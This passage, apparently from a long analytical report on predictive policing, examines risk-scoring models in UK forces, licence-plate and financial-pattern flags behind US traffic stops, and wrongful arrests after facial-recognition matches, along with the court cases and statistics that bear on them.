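In autumn 2016 officers made their own forecasts for 888 suspects without seeing HART's. Officers and HART agreed 56% of the time, compared with about 45% if each had assigned the same number of each forecast at random. They disagreed most about which suspects were high risk, and officers gave that rating to only 10% of the suspects HART had rated high risk. Urwin suggests that officers avoided the highest and lowest ratings for fear of making a serious mistake.

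This shows that an officer who simply accepted HART's forecasts would have rated far more suspects as high risk, but it isn't an override rate, because the officers didn't know what HART had forecast. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports preliminary research from a two-year pilot, overseen by Barnes, which found HART slightly more accurate than custody sergeants. That comparison doesn't show whether officers made better decisions with HART than without it, which is the kind of question the Dane County trial tested with judges.

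Durham no longer uses HART. Urwin had already raised the need to rebuild the model as crime patterns changed, and the cost of doing so.

### Avon and Somerset's models

Avon and Somerset Police, whose area includes Bristol, built at least 23 models to predict risks such as committing burglary, missing court and becoming a victim of domestic abuse. The Bristol Cable (2020) reported that the force gave about 250,000 known offenders a score from 1 to 100 for their risk of reoffending. Wilding and Burgess describe an Offender Management App designed to hold data on about 300,000 people.

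The force also worked with Bristol City Council on the Think Family Database, which holds information on nearly half a million people, including police intelligence, mental health records and free school meals. Two models used such data to score children's risk of sexual and criminal exploitation. Researchers at Cardiff University warned in 2018 that some of the variables could be "proxies for poverty". Gary Davies, who ran the project, says the highest scores mostly went to children whom social workers already knew.

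The scores got worse after the police began relying on their own records alone. They wanted one model for all five council areas but couldn't get data from the other councils. Staff said that vulnerable children stopped appearing in the results. One complained that recent victims of sexual offences scored below people who had committed burglaries. Another had been checking all 30 names on a list by emailing colleagues, but mostly gave up because it took so long.

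The Bristol Cable (2026) found that the models were shut down in May 2023, after the council concluded that they were "not fit for operational use". The charity Social Finance, which reviewed the project, could not find the source code or the list of variables. The council says that analytics never replaced professional judgement, and Davies says that staff neither understood nor valued the scores. That is plausible, given what staff told the reviewers. But without records of how the models worked, a family has little chance of finding out whether a score affected their child.

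Eticas, which audited VioGén from outside, reviewed performance data on 13 of the force's models for Wilding and Burgess. It found that most had low precision, which is the share of flagged people who have the predicted outcome. For more than three years, fewer than one in ten of a burglary model's flags were correct. The force replied that it had never deployed that model and that an automated process had kept testing an old file.

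Avon and Somerset Police have published 2025 figures for a model that predicts violent offending, giving it 97% accuracy, 73% precision and 38% recall (the share of actual offenders it finds). The unrounded figures exactly fit a test on 5,122 people, 197 of whom offended. In such a test, the model would have flagged 102 people, been right about 74 of them and missed 123 offenders. Flagging nobody would have been 96% accurate. The force also reports a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.72, which summarises all four kinds of right and wrong prediction. But the other three figures give a coefficient of about 0.51, so at least one of the published numbers must be wrong.

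In the same release, a model for victims of violence has a precision of 99.3% and a recall of 99.9%. No one predicts violence that accurately, so most likely the inputs included information about the outcome, or the model was performing an easier task than prediction.

Avon and Somerset Police says it checks its models regularly after deployment and switches them off when appropriate. It also monitors average scores for white people and people of colour, and found no significant difference. Eticas rightly objects that this does not test for discriminatory outcomes. Two groups with the same average score can still have very different false positive rates.

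The force has a data science ethics group, but it had never met. A spokesperson explained that "no model has been produced for which potential ethical issues have been identified". The force was therefore relying on the people who built the models to notice the problems that would cause the group to meet. Cardoso's *Police use of AI* (2026), written for the campaign group Liberty, contrasts this with a 2016 police ethics committee's advice that the force must tell the public what it was doing.

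John Pegram, who leads a police accountability group in Bristol, asked in 2024 how the force was using his data. It first refused to say, then confirmed he was in the Offender Management App. It later told him he had no risk score because it had not linked him to an offence in the past two years. In July 2025 his lawyers told the force he intended to bring a legal challenge. In 2026 the force was still using the app and said it was looking for an independent party to review its models.

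### The homicide-prediction project

The UK Ministry of Justice has also studied whether police data could help predict who will kill. Boris Johnson's government commissioned the work in 2021, and Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties, later described it as a secret project to predict murderers.

In its reply, *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), the Ministry of Justice called the Homicide Prediction Project a pilot "for research purposes only". It said the predictions would not affect anyone's passage through the justice system and that there were no plans to give them to police. The study covered people with at least one conviction and a full probation risk assessment. In a second reply, *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2024), the ministry refused to answer most of the new questions because they repeated the first set, and said it had carried out no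 internal reviews of the project.

The ministry published the results under a milder name, *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025). The study used more than 1,500 variables and covered 274,811 people. Only 4.5% of the men and 1.9% of the women went on to commit serious violence, so even a good model would wrongly flag many people. Data from the Greater Manchester and West Midlands police covered 8.7% of the people studied, and the researchers found no evidence that these data significantly improved the predictions. They caution that the sample was too small to test many of their ideas.

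Setchi and colleagues say that the research has no immediate effect on anyone's case but could inform future risk scores. They recommend taking account of behaviour in prison and trying a newer kind of model that people can still inspect. The ministry already uses a system called OASys to score people in prison and on probation. According to Statewatch, staff use it on more than 1,300 people a day. The government planned to replace OASys with a new digital tool in 2026, so the findings could influence decisions about individuals.

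Setchi and colleagues also encourage police forces to develop their own predictors of serious violence for people with convictions, with safeguards against bad data and bias. Forces that do so may find it hard to win support. Jorgensen and colleagues asked 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to assess 13 uses of AI in policing. The participants, half of whom were police, were open to most of the uses. But all four groups that rated the risk profiling of individuals said that police should not deploy it, and they objected to the idea itself rather than to how well the software worked. The organisers had mostly invited people already involved in work on racial disparities, so officers at a typical police station might have been more favourable.

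## Driving and spending patterns as grounds for a police stop in the United States

Chicago and Durham scored people the police had already arrested. American police also stop drivers because of where they have been or how they have spent money, and these drivers may have no police record. The officer usually gives a minor traffic offence as the reason. A judge who reviews the stop may never find out why the police were interested in that car.

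### From plate scans to a flag

A number-plate reader records when and where it reads each plate. Once a database holds scans from many cameras, a search for one plate produces a rough travel history. The history leaves out places without cameras, so a missing scan doesn't show that the car wasn't there.

An officer or analyst can then look at the scans and decide that the history is suspicious, or software can search everyone's scans for certain patterns and send an alert. Journalists and campaigners often call both methods "AI", but the method affects how anyone can check the result. A lawyer can question an analyst in court about their reasons but can't cross-examine a program. The program's owner can instead run it on old records and count how often it is wrong.

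Schneier on Security's *Applying AI to License Plate Surveillance* describes how software in Westchester County, New York, examined the driving patterns of anyone who passed one of the county's 480 cameras over two years. The cameras scanned more than 16 million plates a week. One driver's lawyer called this "dragnet surveillance", but the driver eventually pleaded guilty to a drug trafficking charge, according to The Autowire's *AI Is Analyzing Driving Patterns To Profile Criminals*.

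Flock Safety, a large supplier of plate readers, offers similar software to police. Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), objected that the company had begun to flag "suspicious" movements. According to Greenwood (2026), in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*, Flock's features have included "Multi-State Insights" and a search for vehicles that often appear together. A newer Flock system lets officers use open-ended questions to search plate scans, arrest records, case files and data bought from brokers. The resulting flags depend on both the officer's question and how the program selects cars in response.

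### The Border Patrol's programme

The best-documented programme belongs to the U.S. Border Patrol. Tau and Burke (2025) investigated it for the Associated Press in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, using interviews with eight former officials and thousands of pages of records. They found that the agency monitors millions of drivers. It analyses the data for what it calls "patterns of life" and looks for abnormal routes, such as ones that seem to avoid its checkpoints. An algorithm can flag an unusual pattern for a person to inspect, and agents may then ask local police to stop the car.

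Tau and Burke couldn't find out how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick turnaround, but they learned that the agency has treated back roads, rental cars and short trips to the border region as suspicious. Those criteria must cover a great many innocent people.

Some tips seem to come from people reading the scans themselves. Tau and Burke obtained more than 70 pages of group chats from the summer of 2025, in which Border Patrol agents and Texas deputies swapped tips about cars. Often the only ground for a tip was a quick trip to the border region and back.

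The network extends far from the border. One camera near Phoenix was more than 120 miles from Mexico. For a time the Border Patrol also had access to at least 1,600 Flock plate readers in 22 states. A federal grant programme called Operation Stonegarden pays local police for plate readers and for overtime spent on Border Patrol priorities. Congress gave the programme $450 million for four years, up from $342 million over the previous four.

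U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, replied that plate readers help it identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework" governs their use. It declined to describe specific operations, citing national security. Flock said it had paused its pilot programmes with CBP "for now". OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reports that Senator Edward Markey asked CBP for details and wrote that the surveillance raised serious constitutional concerns.

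One of the stops involved Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who was driving packages from South Carolina towards the Mexican border in February 2025. The Border Patrol told police in Kingsville, Texas, that his truck might contain contraband. An officer pulled him over for doing 50 mph in a 45 mph zone and questioned him about his route. Gutierrez Lugo agreed to a search, which found no contraband. But he had thousands of dollars in cash with him, so the officer arrested him anyway, for suspected money laundering. Gutierrez Lugo's supervisor said the money came from customers who usually pay in cash. Prosecutors never charged him and eventually dropped their attempt to seize the cash and the truck, but his employer estimates that the legal fees came to $20,000.

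In that case the search should have corrected the flag. Instead, the officer found a new reason for suspicion in something he saw only because of the flag.

### Spending patterns and the Olson stop

The Border Patrol also looks at people's finances, through units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. Cox (2026) revealed the name in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, published by the technology news site 404 Media, and identified one team in the Spokane sector, near Canada, and another in the Laredo sector, near Mexico.

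In May 2026, Sergeant James Beck of the Montana Highway Patrol pulled over Kyle Olson, who was driving across the state. Beck said a tinted cover and a luggage holder partly blocked Olson's number plate, and told him, "that's our reason for stopping you". Olson had cannabis products in the car. He told Cox he works on a licensed cannabis farm in California and was taking them home to Wisconsin. Officers tested his blood and charged him with driving under the influence, and he later faced a charge of possession with intent to distribute.

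Olson's defence then received a document by Matthew Phelps, a Border Patrol agent on the Spokane team. *The Highway Tip Sheet* (Uncovered Investigates, 2026), a newsletter that follows up Cox's report, quotes Phelps as citing "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". Beck also wrote that Phelps had told him about a vehicle with "indicators of possible narcotics trafficking".

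Phelps wrote that he reviews databases and passes what he learns to local police. An analyst therefore made the referral, although software may have brought Olson to his attention. CBP told 404 Media that its work is lawful and subject to oversight, but it wouldn't discuss its methods or data. According to *CBP's Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, an analysis by the privacy group EPIC, CBP has also refused to explain how it acquired the financial records.

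The tip was right in that Olson had cannabis in the car, but his work is a reason for caution about the method. Many banks avoid cannabis businesses, so people in the legal trade often deal in cash, and their finances could look much like a drug dealer's.

### The ACLU's collection of stops

*Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026) describes several more cases. In one, from September 2025, an officer stopped Grace Knowles during a long road trip and said she had been in the left lane too long. He later told her that he was with the FBI and that a scan of her plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns". He had also suspected her of lying about visiting New Orleans, because the system had no scans of her car there. He relaxed when she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum in the city.

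That pamphlet was the first evidence in the encounter that didn't come from the surveillance system. The officer's other test was poor because it counted a gap in camera coverage as a sign of dishonesty.

Stanley writes that a surveillance system had classified her travel as suspicious, but from Knowles's account, the officer could have looked at her scans and reached that conclusion himself. In another of Stanley's examples, local police targeted a Wisconsin man after noting his trips to Michigan, where marijuana is legal. In another, officers questioned a California grandmother about her visits to casinos, but this was at a border crossing, where they don't need any suspicion to question someone.

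| Driver | Data | Who or what picked out the driver | Reason given for the stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schott, Texas, 2022 | Travel, including a hotel stay | Border Patrol agents; any role for software is unclear | Drifting out of lane | Search found nothing |
| Gutierrez Lugo, Texas, 2025 | Plate scans | Border Patrol; software or agent unclear | Speeding by 5 mph | Arrest over cash, no charges |
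| Knowles, on the way to Florida, 2025 | Plate scans | Officer or software, unclear | Too long in the left lane | Released after questions |
| Olson, Montana, 2026 | Financial activity | Border Patrol analyst; any role for software is unclear | Obstructed plate | Criminal charges |

### The stop of Alek Schott

Alek Schott, who sells oilfield supplies, had driven from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, stayed the night and set off home the next day. Court records that Tau and Burke reviewed show that federal agents knew about the trip, and knew that he had stayed in a hotel about 80 miles from the border and met a female colleague there. Carrizo Springs is in an oil-producing area, so a business trip was an obvious explanation.

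Joel Babb, a Bexar County sheriff's deputy, pulled Schott over near San Antonio on 16 March 2022 at the Border Patrol's request. Babb said Schott had drifted out of his lane. Reason's *Mass Surveillance Is Powering a New Era of Pretextual Traffic Stops* (2025) reports that Schott's dashcam later showed he hadn't. According to Stanley, Babb eventually admitted that the claim was false.

Reason describes what followed, drawing on Schott's lawsuit. Babb had Schott sit in the police car and questioned him for about ten minutes about his work and travel. Babb said his unit didn't write traffic tickets and was looking for crimes such as drug and people smuggling. Schott refused to let him search the truck, so Babb called for a drug dog. In body camera footage, a reflection in the truck shows the dog's handler gesturing upwards just before the dog puts its paws on the vehicle. The handler recorded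 this as an alert to drugs. Officers then searched the truck for 40 minutes and found nothing.

Babb told Schott that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". When Schott complained to the sheriff's office, staff told him he could file a lawsuit if he didn't like how it worked. He sued with the help of the Institute for Justice, a non-profit law firm.

Accounts of what started the stop differ. Koithan (2026), in *Federal jury finds Bexar County Sheriff's Flock surveillance-powered traffic stops unconstitutional*, attributes the programme to Flock. Reason credits AI-powered plate readers, and Stanley credits a federal fusion centre, an office where agencies share intelligence. Tau and Burke give the most specific account, based on court records, and attribute the request to Border Patrol agents. Babb testified that federal agents watch travel patterns through plate scans and other technology,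 so an algorithm could have flagged the trip first, but the evidence Tau and Burke report doesn't show that one did.

### What the jury decided

On 28 September 2026, a federal jury found Bexar County liable for running an unconstitutional traffic stop scheme, according to the Institute for Justice's *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026). Putman (2026) explains in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* that the verdict centred on evidence that no lane violation had happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom.

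The second finding matters because an American county has to pay for an employee's violation of someone's rights only if the person suing shows that the county's own policy or custom caused it. The jury therefore held the county responsible for how it ran these stops, rather than treating the case as one deputy's lie.

The verdict didn't ban using plate readers to find suspicious travel. The defendant was the county, not the Border Patrol, and the jury didn't have to decide whether federal agents could lawfully collect Schott's travel history or whether their method for choosing drivers was accurate. "Strikes down" is a strong term for a jury verdict, since only a judge can order a programme to end. A verdict also doesn't set a precedent for other courts, though it gives other counties a financial reason to review how their deputies justify stops.

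### When a pattern is enough for a stop

Police don't need a traffic offence to stop a driver if they have reasonable suspicion of a crime, and a travel pattern can contribute to that suspicion. In *Sokolow*, the U.S. Supreme Court found reasonable suspicion in a set of travel details that were each innocent alone. It applied similar reasoning to driving in *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), in which a Border Patrol agent had stopped a minivan in Arizona. The driver was on a remote road that smugglers used to avoid a checkpoint, around the time agents changed shifts, and the people inside behaved oddly. The Court upheld the stop because these facts together amounted to reasonable suspicion.

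Other courts have rejected weaker patterns. Techdirt's *Court Shuts Down Trooper's Attempt To Portray New-ish Minivans With Imperfect Drivers* (2018) describes a trooper who said that newer minivans carrying more than one person suggested drug trafficking. The trooper had found drugs in the spare tyre, but the court excluded them because there had been no traffic offence or reasonable suspicion. Kansas troopers learned in training to suspect anyone on an interstate highway, because these roads are supposedly "drug corridors". A federal judge ruled that the force's practices violated drivers' rights, according to Techdirt's *Federal Judge Says State Troopers’ ‘Kansas Two Step’ Bullshit Violates The Rights*.

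A pattern is good evidence only if few innocent drivers share it. Long-distance travel on an interstate is almost no evidence of a crime. Repeatedly leaving the main road just before a checkpoint and rejoining it just after is stronger evidence, though some drivers who do this may live there. A judge can make this comparison only if the police describe the pattern rather than merely report that a system flagged the car.

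The officer who makes a stop doesn't always need to know the facts behind a flag. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court held that police could stop someone based on another department's bulletin, as long as the department that issued it had reasonable suspicion. By the same logic, Beck could have relied on Phelps, but a court would then have to examine what Phelps knew.

Courts also disagree about whether police need a warrant to look up a driver's travel history. Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports that a judge excluded evidence because an Oklahoma deputy had searched a plate-reader database without a warrant. The deputy had started following a rental car only because it had California plates. In what appears to be the same case, Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment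 rights* (2026) quotes a federal judge who called the system "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance". But in January 2026 another court upheld the use of plate readers in Norfolk, Virginia, which had recorded one man's location 475 times in four months, according to the Institute for Justice (2026).

### Hidden motives and real offences

Most police who act on these tips avoid the question of reasonable suspicion by finding a traffic offence. *Whren v. United States* (1996) allows this. Plainclothes drug officers in Washington, D.C., became suspicious of a truck that waited unusually long at a stop sign. It then turned without signalling and sped off, and when they stopped it they saw bags of crack cocaine. The defendants argued that the traffic offences were an excuse, and that officers on drug duty wouldn't normally have enforced them.

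The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the stop. It held that if an officer has probable cause to believe a driver broke a traffic law, the officer's real motive doesn't make the stop unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment. The Court added that the Constitution still forbids stopping drivers because of their race, but a driver has to challenge this under the Equal Protection Clause.

A practical argument for this rule is that it saves judges from guessing what an officer was thinking, and that someone who was speeding has broken the law whatever the officer hoped to find. However, traffic codes are so broad that requiring an offence does little to limit stops. The ACLU of Minnesota's *Why Police Traffic Stops Are Dangerous and Ineffective* puts the number of reasons for a stop at more than 500 in many states. Babb testified that there are "thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for" in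 Texas.

Schott could challenge his stop because he had footage showing he had committed no offence. If he had drifted over the line once, the stop would probably have been lawful under *Whren*, even though the tip about him would have been just as bad. Gutierrez Lugo was reportedly driving 5 mph over the limit. Drivers' legal protection against a bad flag can therefore depend on whether they were driving slightly over the limit or had a dashcam.

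Even if a traffic stop is lawful under *Whren*, police can't prolong it to wait for a drug dog unless they have reasonable suspicion, as the Supreme Court held in *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015). If police rely on a flag for that suspicion, the facts behind it could matter again. But a driver who agrees to a search, as Gutierrez Lugo did, usually gives up this protection.

### How the flag stays out of court

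Parallel construction means creating a second, public explanation for a police action to hide its real source. For example, a federal agent sends a deputy a tip, the deputy follows the car until the driver commits a traffic offence, and the police report mentions the offence but not the tip. Officers call these "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops. If the case reaches court, the judge asks whether the offence happened. The judge and the defence have little reason to ask about an algorithm or analyst if they don't know one was involved.

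Tau and Burke found several ways officials kept the source hidden. Babb testified that he typically wrote "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports, which indicates that there was a tip but not who sent it. He had deleted the group chat he shared with federal agents, though Schott's lawyers recovered some messages. Former officials said the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details about its hidden cameras.

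The Olson case is a partial exception. At the roadside, Beck gave Olson only the plate as the reason for the stop, but Beck and Phelps both recorded the tip in writing, and the defence received Phelps's document. This gives Olson's lawyers a chance to challenge the analysis. If the plate really was obstructed, however, the analysis may be irrelevant under *Whren*.

Discovering the surveillance doesn't guarantee a remedy either. Reason's *Was It a Coincidental Traffic Stop or AI-Powered Surveillance* (2026) describes a man named Ferranti, whose lawyers learned that police had monitored him before his arrest. They argued unsuccessfully that it was unconstitutional to watch someone because of his past crimes. He was sentenced to up to two and a half years for possessing cannabis with intent to distribute.

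Secrecy also distorts what courts learn about how accurate the flags are. Judges mostly see flags that turned out to be right, because a search that finds drugs usually leads to a prosecution, in which the defence can ask for records. If a search finds nothing, the case doesn't reach a court unless the driver sues.

### "Synthetic suspicion"

In *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, Laperruque (2026) argues that police are letting AI create the justification for their actions instead of using it to help examine evidence. Suspicion should come from signs of wrongdoing that a person has assessed. If officers act because a program labelled someone suspicious, there may have been no such assessment. Laperruque's examples include face matching and the location scores that immigration officers use to choose places to raid. He also warns that parallel construction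 hides these methods from the people they affect.

The concern about missing human judgement fits some systems better than others. Laperruque describes the stops in Stanley's collection as based on AI scans, but people were involved in both Schott's and Olson's cases. An analyst referred Olson, and the Border Patrol agents in Schott's case knew about his hotel and his colleague but still reached a bad conclusion. Human review of each flag wouldn't have helped Schott if the reviewer also thought an overnight trip towards the border was suspicious.

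In many of these stops, the flag determines whom the police follow, and a traffic offence then provides the legal justification. This strengthens Laperruque's point about secrecy. A court would test an AI system if the police relied on it to establish reasonable suspicion, but it may never see one used only to select drivers.

### The case for pattern-based leads

Police have always formed hunches about routes and vehicles. One former Border Patrol official told Tau and Burke that the programme was a more technologically sophisticated version of what agents already did. A written rule applied to every car could be fairer than an officer's instinct, which may reflect the driver's race or accent. A flag that is usually wrong can still greatly help police decide where to look, as in the invented example of a million drivers. Smuggling rarely has a victim who calls the police, so without patterns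 to look for, officers would have to rely on informants and luck.

The evidence that these leads work is thin. The Westchester guilty plea is one success among an unknown number of flags. A former agent in California said the programme found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizures based solely on plate patterns. If Babb's "nine times out of 10" was accurate, one search in ten found something. That may well be better than searching cars at random, but his remark wasn't limited to drivers whom federal agents had picked out.

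The Border Patrol could settle much of this by recording every tip and the result of every stop, including stops that found nothing, and comparing the stops that began with a tip with those that didn't. Analysts could also check a flag before asking for a stop. In Schott's case, looking at his employer's business might have explained the trip.

The best argument for secrecy is that smugglers would change their routes if they knew which ones attracted attention. That is a good reason not to publish the criteria, but it doesn't justify leaving the tip out of a police report. A judge can examine sensitive details in private, and a driver can answer a claim about their own trip without knowing how the agency assesses other trips.

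## Match and location scores used to make arrests

Police can use a travel pattern to pick out a car to follow, and a face match to get a name for an arrest warrant. In three American cases that became public in 2026, a wrong face match led to months in jail. Immigration officers also use face matches, along with scores for how likely someone is to live at a particular address.

### What a face search returns

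The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for Robert Dillon, a Florida man, explains how a facial recognition search works. An officer uploads a picture of the unknown person, called the probe image, which is often a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a numerical code, compares it with the code for every photo in a database, and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then lists the most similar faces, sometimes hundreds. At most one person on the list is the offender, who may not be at the top. If the database has no photo of the offender, everyone on the list is the wrong person.

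Some programs show the similarity score as a percentage, but a score of 93% doesn't mean a 93% chance that the two photos show the same person. The score depends only on the two photos, while the chance of a correct match also depends on whether the offender is in the database and how many other people in it look like the offender.

Suppose one stranger in a million would get a very high score against a particular blurry probe image. A database of 10,000 mugshots has only about a 1% chance of containing such a stranger. Florida's shared system, FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If each image showed a different person, nearly 40 strangers would get a very high score. Police want large databases because they are more likely to include the offender. But when the offender isn't in the database, the top result is the best lookalike among millions, and may be very convincing.

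James Craig, a former Detroit police chief, said that facial recognition used by itself would misidentify people 96% of the time, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in an earlier case. That was his estimate, not a test result. Clearview AI, whose database contains billions of pictures, says its product "generates leads" and doesn't make identifications (A&E's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026)). Police policies usually treat matches as leads too. It is less clear what an officer has to add to a lead before making an arrest.

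### When the second check repeats the first

An officer might show a witness the candidate's photo among photos of several "fillers", people known to be innocent. Police choose fillers who resemble the candidate. But the software selected the candidate for resembling the offender, so the candidate will usually look more like the offender than any of the fillers. A witness with a good memory may therefore pick the candidate even if the candidate is innocent.

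Some invented numbers show how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a witness picks the real offender's photo 80% of the time. If an anonymous tip led police to an innocent person, who may look nothing like the offender, the witness might pick that person 10% of the time. A guilty suspect is then eight times as likely to be picked as an innocent one, so the identification is strong evidence. If a face search led police to the innocent person, the witness might pick them 60% of the time. A guilty suspect is then only a third more likely to be picked, so the identification adds very little.

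An officer who compares the two photos can also be wrong about whether they match. Even professional face examiners got about 30% of answers wrong in simulated searches, according to the ACLU.

Dillon's complaint alleges an even weaker check. Police in Jacksonville Beach suspected him of trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's, and the witness who picked his photo hadn't seen the crime. The suspect was supposedly a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. A search of plate-reader records hadn't found his vehicles in the county around that time. That result didn't clear him, because cameras miss many cars, but the complaint says the officer left it out of the warrant application.

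### The arrest of Kimberlee Williams

In December 2019, someone posing as a customer withdrew money from the customer's account at a SunTrust bank branch in Potomac, Maryland. Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail for this and related frauds. Her lawyers at the ACLU (2026) described the investigation in a letter to the Montgomery County police chief, quoting the memos and emails involved.

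A bank investigator sent a security camera image to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and sent back Williams's name. In March 2020 the bank investigator told Montgomery County police that facial recognition had suggested Williams as a match and that a comparison with her old arrest photos had confirmed it.

Detective Brandon Mengedoht wrote in an email that he was unsure how the bank had identified Williams and would need "a separate verification". Her lawyers found no sign that anyone did one. Another detective, Michael Adami, compared the photos himself and applied for charges. In his application, he noted that Oklahoma police had arrested Williams in 2017 for writing bad cheques. He wrote that the bank investigator had "developed Williams as the suspect", but didn't mention the face search. The magistrate therefore had the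 kind of bare conclusion that the Supreme Court warned about in *Ventresca*.

According to Yu and Wessler in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, the bank investigator told police in two other counties that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams, a suspect in the Montgomery County case. Those counties charged her too, so a single search by an unknown person led to charges in three counties.

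In June 2021, guards at an Oklahoma military base found the warrant during an identity check and detained her. In a police interview the next month, she offered to take a polygraph and said relatives could give her an alibi. The Daily Record (2026) reports that the officer interrupted her to say she wasn't telling the truth. A polygraph would have proved little, but he could have called her relatives to check the alibi.

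The detectives could have checked much of the evidence before the arrest.

| Evidence | What it could have told them |
|---|---|
| The face search | Who ran it, which image they used and how many other people it listed |
| Williams's criminal record | She worked in Oklahoma and had no recorded contact with Maryland |
| Her public Facebook posts | She was in Oklahoma at the time |
| Phone location and payment records | Where she was on the days of the withdrawals |
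| A fraudulent cheque from a related case | The name of another possible suspect |

Her distant address didn't prove her innocence, since fraudsters travel, but it should have made the detectives ask where she was that week. They had time to ask, because the arrest came 15 months after the bank's memo.

Montgomery County prosecutors dropped their case in October 2021, but Williams spent two more months in another county's jail. She didn't learn for years how she had become a suspect. By the time her lawyers wrote to the police, the deadline for a malicious prosecution claim had passed, so they asked for an apology and policy changes instead.

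### Angela Lipps and the fake ID

Angela Lipps of Tennessee was arrested in July 2025 over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had searched Clearview using the photo on a fake ID the suspect had shown, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Even a perfect match would have identified only the person pictured on the card, who was not necessarily the person using it. Lipps was released on Christmas Eve after her bank records showed she had been in Tennessee. Part of her time in custody in Tennessee was for alleged probation violations.

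Ratanpal (2026) reported for MPR News that Fargo's police chief apologised in March 2026 for mistakes in the case. His interim successor told A&E that the investigation "could have been more complete", but said prosecutors might still refile the charges. Lipps is suing for $10 million. The city denies her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

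### How many wrongful arrests?

In April 2026, Yu and Wessler of the ACLU named 14 people whom American police had wrongly arrested after relying on a false face match. By July the ACLU had added a fifteenth, Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, who spent nearly three months in jail over a car theft in Jacksonville, Florida. The ACLU's count doesn't include Alain Vizcay Osorio, who was jailed in Kentucky and whose lawsuit a federal judge ruled on in November, so there are at least 16 known cases. Tom's Hardware's *Facial recognition is jailing the wrong people* gives a different count, calling Lipps at least the ninth.

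The true number is probably higher. Wessler told A&E that police often don't tell defence lawyers or judges that they used a face search. A Chicago police training presentation quoted by Laperruque advised officers, "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence." A candidate list could help the defence because it names other people who resemble the offender.

These counts can't give an error rate, because nobody has published how many searches police run or how many lead to the right person. In a Cleveland murder case, police searched a man's home after a face search and found evidence they used to charge him. The match may have been correct, but the ACLU of Ohio says police hid the face search from the judge who issued the warrant, so the judge had no chance to assess it. The trial judge threw out the evidence, and prosecutors appealed.

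The cases don't show a trend either. Laperruque cites the three long jail stays reported over the past year as a sign that police are relying more on face matches. But Kimberlee Williams was arrested in 2021, and her arrest took almost five years to become public.

Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black. Its letter about Williams cites older government tests in which false matches were up to 100 times more common for Black and Asian faces. With some programs, older Black women were over 3,000 times more likely to be falsely matched than younger Eastern European men. Neither figure is an average, and newer software may do better. Differences in whom police investigate could also contribute to the list's racial makeup.

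### What counts as corroboration

Osorio's lawsuit accuses a detective in Florence, Kentucky, of relying solely on a face match to arrest him for cheque fraud. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss it. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that he said the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage he also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violate clearly established rights. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court hasn't yet decided whether Osorio's account is true.

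The ruling, as reported, leaves room to argue about what counts as corroboration. Detroit adopted a stricter rule in 2024 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020 after a false match and a photo line-up. According to the ACLU, which represented him, Detroit police may not seek an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a line-up or other human identification. Before a line-up is held, a supervisor must also confirm that reliable, independent evidence links the suspect to the crime. Indiana has a similar law.

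Under Detroit's rule, Adami would have needed more than his photo comparison to corroborate the match, such as a record placing Kimberlee Williams in Maryland. Montgomery County now requires "additional, independently obtained evidence", but the ACLU wants the county to state explicitly that a visual comparison doesn't qualify. The ACLU says that in most of the known cases, police made the arrest despite a warning not to rely on the match alone. Adding a second reviewer, as European Union law requires for some biometric matches, may not help much if both reviewers only compare the same photos.

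Some crimes leave police with only a video and a witness, and Detroit's rule may force officers to give up on a correct lead if they can't find anything else. But phone, payment or travel records can often provide independent evidence, and checking them is much less harmful than jailing the wrong person.

There is little evidence of the settlement's effect. Detroit's three known wrongful arrests happened between July 2019 and February 2023. The ACLU's list has none from after the settlement, but it also has none from the rest of 2023, before the new rules, and later cases may not be public yet. Detroit could provide better evidence by publishing how many face matches supervisors rejected for lack of other evidence, and what later investigation found.

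### Address scores and face scans in immigration enforcement

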